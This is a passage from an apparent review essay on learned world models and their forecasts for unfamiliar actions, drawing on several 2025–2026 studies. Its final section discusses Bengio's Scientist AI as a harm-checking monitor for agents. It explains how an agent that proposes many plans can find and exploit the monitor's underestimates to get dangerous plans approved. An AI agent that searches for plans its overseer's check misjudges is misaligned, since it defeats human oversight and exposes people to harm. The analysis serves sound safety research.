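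To plan, the agent simulates many sequences of actions, picking one tree at random for each forecast. Over many simulations, an action's value is therefore an average over the trees. The agent gets no bonus for trying actions on which the trees disagree.

Hester and Stone illustrate this with a robot learning to kick a ball. A successful kick earns 20 points. If the robot shifts its weight by more than 5 centimetres, it falls and loses 1,000 points. After some falls, three of five trees might forecast a fall for a shift of 4 centimetres, while the other two forecast a successful kick. The average is (3 × −1,000 + 2 × 20) / 5 = −592, so the robot avoids that shift. If only one tree forecast a fall, the average would still be −184.

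The agent therefore gathers new data where some trees forecast a success and none forecasts a fall. An earlier method, BOSS, plans each action using whichever of its models is most optimistic about that action. With BOSS, the robot would keep testing the 4-centimetre shift and others like it and would fall many times, but it would eventually find the best kick. TEXPLORE would miss that kick if it required a 4-centimetre shift.

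This caution begins only after the first fall. Until then, no tree can forecast a fall, because the records contain none.

Most current world models are neural networks, which may continue a slope or return to an average far from the data, so their forecasts don't necessarily level off. But they also learn from records of past actions, and those records contain no more information about an untried action than a random forest's training data does.

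### Real effects and imagined effects

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, ran the same actions in a simulator and in several world models, then compared the effects. These models turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and forecast the next latent state. In the main test, a simulated robot called Cheetah runs, and the outcome is the speed of its torso five steps later. The test has four steps:

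1. Fit a linear formula that reads the robot's speed from the latent states of real images, and check it on new images.
2. From the same starting state, try six matched changes to the motor commands in the simulator. Check that the formula can detect their effects in the real final images.
3. Run the same commands through the world model, and apply the formula to the final states it forecasts.
4. Compare the forecast effects with the real ones, and the model's errors with those of a no-change forecast.

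The test used 96 sets of three starting states for each model. The table shows R² for each part of the test. A negative R² for the forecast effects means they were less accurate than a forecast of no effect. LeWorldModel learns from video without rewards. PreJEPA adds a trained predictor to a fixed, pretrained image network. In Finger Spin, a robotic finger spins an object on a hinge.

| Task and model | Reading the current state | Reading real effects | Forecasting effects |
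|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, all three LeWorldModel runs represented the robot's current speed, but their forecasts of how actions would change it were far worse than forecasting no change. Someone checking only the overall forecast could easily have missed this, because the forecast change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. The speed part of the forecast change, however, was nearly unrelated to the real effect on speed and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

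PreJEPA failed less badly because it shrank its predicted effects towards zero, so its forecasts of changes in speed were about as useful as forecasting no change. On Finger Spin, one LeWorldModel run did worse than the no-change forecast, and the other two predicted part of the effect.

The Finger Spin results are easier to interpret because the formula recovered about three quarters of the variation in the real effects there, compared with at most a fifth for LeWorldModel on Cheetah. The weaker formula makes the size of the Cheetah failure uncertain, although the formula could still detect effects in the real images. The starting states came from a policy that performs the task, so the failures did not require unusual situations. Vakalis does not establish what caused them.

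A world model can have this problem even when it forecasts rewards accurately. Vakalis also examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model trained with task rewards. All five forecast rewards with small errors, but the models with larger errors about the robot's movement tended to earn less reward when used for planning (a rank correlation of −0.90). The largest model had one of the smallest reward errors, the largest movement error and by far the worst planning results. These results are a reason for caution, but five related models on one task can't establish a general rule.

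### When models agree on a wrong forecast

Vakalis also tested whether ensemble disagreement could identify bad forecasts. Across the five PreJEPA runs, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with forecast error when the actions came from a policy that performs the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. In a follow-up, disagreement became less informative as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from familiar behaviour.

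This matters for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. They often use disagreement to avoid relying on bad forecasts. MOPO, a method published in 2020, lowers each forecast reward in proportion to an uncertainty estimate from an ensemble:

adjusted reward = forecast reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method from 2020, MOReL, stops a simulated sequence early when the models' predictions differ too much.

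Suppose λ is 3, and a familiar action has a forecast reward of 10 and a disagreement of 1, so its adjusted reward is 7. An unfamiliar action has a forecast reward of 14, but its real reward is 4. If the models' disagreement about it is 3, its adjusted reward is 5, and the agent chooses the familiar action. If the models all make similar errors and their disagreement is only 1, its adjusted reward is 11, and the agent chooses the unfamiliar action despite its low real reward.

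With a correlation of 0.027, a penalty on disagreement could not separate the good forecasts from the bad among the random actions. It could still steer the agent towards familiar actions if disagreement is higher for random actions in general. Vakalis did not train an agent with MOPO, so the effect on the agent's choices is an inference.

The near-zero correlation was also specific to PreJEPA. In tests that mixed familiar and less familiar situations, disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA but made it slightly worse for the other two models. For those two, distance alone correlated much less with error than disagreement did, at 0.521 and 0.140. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement as the default warning sign, and distance only for models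 on which somebody has tested it.

Models may agree on wrong forecasts because their imagined sequences drift back towards familiar states. PreJEPA's forecasts for different actions were closer together than the real results and moved towards the training data, even as the real robot went elsewhere. Models trained on the same data could easily agree about such states, although Vakalis does not claim that this caused the failure.

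### New combinations of familiar states and actions

A world model can learn to ignore the action, as Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnyGoal*. Suppose that in the training data, a robot to the left of a block always moves one unit right. The rule "the robot moves one unit right" then fits those records as well as "the robot moves as commanded". A model that learned the first rule will forecast a move to the right even when a planner tests a command to move left.

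Nam and colleagues tested how the models' forecasts responded when the action changed but the state stayed the same. The forecasts changed less in situations where the recorded actions varied little because of the goal. A small change can be correct, but we would expect this pattern if the models had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions.

Their benchmark trains a model on one task and tests it on another in the same simulated world. In one pair, the training task is to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the test task is to move around without touching the block. The benchmark has eight test tasks, based on four training tasks. The researchers checked that the individual states and actions were familiar but many of the combinations were rare, like the farmer's untried mix of water and fertilizer.

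Some models were given the true positions of the robot and objects, to separate errors about movement from errors in reading images. These models planned as well as before, or better, on test tasks that involved only moving through free space. They did worse on every task that required precise contact with an object, where their forecast errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than on the training task.

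In free space, a motor command has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can combine it with a new position as the additive rule combines two gene edits. But the effect of a push depends on where the robot touches the block, so the model can't treat the command and the block's position separately. Nam and colleagues point out that a new combination can be harmless if each part of the forecast depends on only a few inputs. For example, if the robot's next position depends only on its current position and the command, a new block position doesn't matter as long as that pair is familiar.

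In a navigation task, models that worked from images had lower average forecast errors on the new goal than on the original one, but planning with them reached the new goal less often. Planning with the true positions remained reliable. A lower average forecast error therefore doesn't guarantee better plans.

### Actions that only a planner would propose

Planners often consider actions that no person or robot would normally take. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot with eight joints. In the training data, its legs move in coordination. A standard planner begins by drawing random commands for each joint, which would make the robot twitch instead of walk. In tests on four simpler tasks, an ordinary model's forecast errors were several times larger for the planner's first candidate actions than for recorded actions.

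Their solution is to have the planner search over skills instead of actions. A skill is a code for a sequence of four actions. A small neural network converts action sequences into skills, and converts skills back into actions that suit the current state. During training, a penalty pulls the skills towards the bell-shaped distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates, so a random draw usually produces a movement like those in the records.

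The table shows how often the robot reached its goal, averaged over three world models. The first two rows cover four standard tasks, and the last covers the four-legged robot in a maze.

| Goal | Planning over raw actions | Planning over skills |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps away | 87% | 92% |
| 80 steps away | 42% | 62% |
| Two maze cells away | 0.4% | 38% |

The skills stopped helping when the penalty was removed, and the model with skills was no more accurate on recorded actions than the model without them. The benefit seems to come largely from keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour, much as a trust region does. The method does not make unfamiliar movements easier to forecast, so a robot that needed to make one would still have difficulty predicting the result.

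More accurate forecasts probably explain only part of why skills help. On the block-pushing task, skills raised the success rate even over distances at which they did not reduce the forecast error, perhaps because the planner spent less time on useless movements. In a navigation task with goals 80 steps away, taking the best of one batch of random skills succeeded 94% of the time, but refining the search over several rounds succeeded only 69% of the time. This drop would be expected if the search was exploiting the model's errors, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

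### A planner that succeeded on new tasks

The best evidence on the other side comes from *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026). Its world model forecasts video of what a robot's actions would do. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, proposes a movement and corrects it if the forecast video shows something going wrong. The system then compares several nearby movements and carries out the best one.

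The table gives success rates for π₀.₅, a leading robot policy trained by imitation, and for the planner with and without its world model.

| Test | Imitation policy | Planner without forecasts | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42% | 72% |
| Objects in new places | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10% | 40% | 78% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 10% | 65% |

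The two versions of the planner used the same vision-language model, so the difference in their results shows how much the forecasts helped. The real-robot result comes from 40 trials of two similar tasks, putting a green can or a purple can into a basket.

The researchers adapted the world model to this setting using ten failed attempts to place the green can. It could then forecast successful placements, though its training data contained none. In one case, it forecast that the can would hit the rim of the basket, so the planner raised the gripper and the robot placed the can successfully. The model therefore succeeded at forecasting a new outcome, but the rim forecast is not clear evidence that it can forecast a new kind of accident, because the failed attempts may well have included collisions.

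The way the model receives its actions may be part of the explanation. Most robot world models take an action as a list of numbers. This one takes a picture of the robot's skeleton in each future position, which software calculates from the robot's known geometry. An unfamiliar command therefore becomes a fairly familiar kind of picture, and the model only has to forecast how the objects will respond. The café's owner did something similar by describing delivery as a shorter walk. On measures of video quality, the model beat the best competing models by an average of 11% on familiar tasks and 17% on unfamiliar ones.

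The training data were also more varied than expert demonstrations alone. In tests of the world model, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrated movements, and for the new simulated tasks they collected 50 exploratory runs. They prove that planning with a learned model can require much less data than imitation when there are many tasks, because each record of movement is useful for all of them. In the proof, the model-based learner can choose which actions to explore, so it can collect data on the ones it will need.

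### Tabular models as world models

A pretrained tabular model can also act as a world model. In *An Evaluation of Tabular Foundation Models as Training-Free World Models*, Lee, Takase and Farahat (2026) gave TabPFN a table whose rows each contained a state, the action, if any, and the change that followed. They tested it on three simple physical systems and two simulated walking robots.

With 20 rows, TabPFN's forecasts 20 steps ahead were no better than a no-change forecast on any of the five systems, although its one-step forecasts were better. The method adds each forecast to the table and drops the oldest row, so a short table may soon consist mainly of its own inaccurate forecasts. More rows helped a great deal. On one of the walking robots, the squared error after 20 steps was 4.5 with 20 rows and 0.25 with 500, compared with 1.9 for the no-change forecast. A neural network trained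 on about 800,000 rows had an error of 0.75 on the same robot, but was far more accurate than TabPFN on the other.

TabPFN took about three seconds per forecast on that second robot, roughly 1,000 times as long as the trained network, which is too slow for most planning. Lee and colleagues also replayed the recorded actions in these tests, so the results show how well TabPFN forecasts from little data, not how well it forecasts unfamiliar actions.

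### Language models that forecast AI experiments

AI agents can now propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two machine-learning programs would perform better on a task. Across 18,438 pairs, the better of two models was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was weak at ranking many programs at once, with a rank correlation of about 0.23. Even so, an agent that used such forecasts to decide what to run reached good solutions six times as fast.

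Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, got much better forecasts from a language model, Claude Opus 5, by giving it records of earlier experiments. They collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Claude had to forecast how much each action would improve on a standard recipe. The actions ranged from new learning rates to changes in a model's design.

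The table shows the average rank correlation between forecast and actual gains for experiments that were not in the records. The second row covers five settings in which researchers pretrained small language models, and the records came only from the other four settings.

| Source of the records | Language model without records | Language model with records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression |
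|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same setting | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Other settings | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Nearest neighbours forecasts the result of an experiment from the most similar ones in the records. It did badly across settings because the same change can have a different effect on a different recipe. In one case, the change was a variant of the training method Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so nearest neighbours forecast a gain of 0.018. But the target recipe already used Muon, and the change made the result 0.036 worse. Even without records, the language model forecast that the result would be 0.035 worse, presumably because it could use the recipe and some knowledge of the method.

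These forecasts were good enough to help with decisions. When the language model chose 3 of 16 experiments for a setting with no records of its own, having records from other settings halved the gain it lost, on average, by missing the best one. Having records also mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models ranked the experiments slightly better with records than the strongest did without them.

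The records improved the ranking more than the forecasts of how large each gain would be. The average error across settings fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122, and it rose in one of the five. The transfer tests also involved similar kinds of training. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test experiments from the records, but a language model may have been trained on descriptions of related experiments, so the test experiments may not have been entirely new to it.

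### Whether capable agents must have accurate world models

If every capable agent had to have an accurate world model, success on difficult tasks would be evidence of good forecasts. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this requirement for agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a single step, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of up to n steps. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

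Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses choices between two alternatives. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door. We could ask the agent to try the action 100 times and make the door open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times, and arrange for its first move to show which alternative it is pursuing. A capable agent will usually pursue the likelier one. If we repeat the test with numbers other than 60, the number at which the agent switches shows roughly how often the action opens the door.

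If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error is at most 0.0047, which is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard while treating a rare disaster as impossible.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to identify the action most likely to work and can do so without estimating how likely that is.

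For unfamiliar actions, the theorem's important assumption is that the agent does well on every goal up to a certain length, because these goals can require any action in any state. An agent that meets this condition is already competent with actions that are rare or absent in its training data, so the theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training produces that competence. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, that the probabilities of an action's outcomes never change, and that every state can eventually lead to every other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, such as a robot breaking beyond repair.

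Experiments show that current agents can get better at a set of tasks without getting better at forecasting. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model to forecast what it would observe after each action in a text-based household game. They scored its forecasts against the true next observation in one version and against a real observation from the wrong moment in another. In a third, they assigned rewards by coin flip.

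| Training | Correct forecasts | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% |

Training on wrong observations made the forecasts much worse but preserved nearly all of the improvement in task success. When the game did not list the allowed actions, the agents trained on true observations solved fewer tasks than those trained on wrong ones (9% compared with 15%). After any of these kinds of training, the agents considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, which probably explains much of the improvement.

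This does not contradict the theorem, because agents that solve about a third of their tasks are far from doing well on every goal. An agent's choices could also reflect better information than its written forecasts. But someone who sees an agent succeed on ordinary tasks still has to test its forecasts separately, especially for actions those tasks never required.

### Forecasting harm before an agent acts

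Some safety proposals depend on forecasts of this kind. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They suggested using it to check the actions of AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block it if that probability is above a set limit.

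Such a check would matter most for actions that nobody has tried, because some harms are too serious to learn about by causing them. A model trained only on safe outcomes could fail the same way as the kicking robot that has never fallen. The proposal is meant to avoid this by considering many theories that fit the data, including ones that forecast harm.

Suppose that under one theory the clinic's drug is safe at every dose, and under another it becomes dangerous above dose 10. Both theories fit the records for doses 1 to 10 equally well, so if the system initially gives the second a probability of 5%, reading the records won't change that. The system would block dose 15 if its limit on the probability of danger were 1%, but allow it if the limit were 10%. The decision also depends on the initial probability and on whether the system considered the dangerous theory at all.

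An ensemble of trained models is a substitute that takes less computation, but all of its members may miss the dangerous theory. The PreJEPA results are concerning because disagreement was of almost no use to Vakalis in identifying which forecasts for random actions were wrong.

Checking plans is harder when an agent proposes many of them. Suppose it proposes 1,000 plans, each with a real 5% chance of serious harm, and the limit for approval is 1%. If the system underestimates the risk of 2% of the plans by enough to approve them, the agent can choose from 20 dangerous plans. An agent that searches for plans the system will approve will find these mistakes even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

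The system can be useful without an exact forecast, since it can block any action whose risk is unclear. It could also detect a familiar danger in a new situation, as the robot's world model did with the rim of the basket. But a strict limit would also block many harmless actions, including new ones worth trying.
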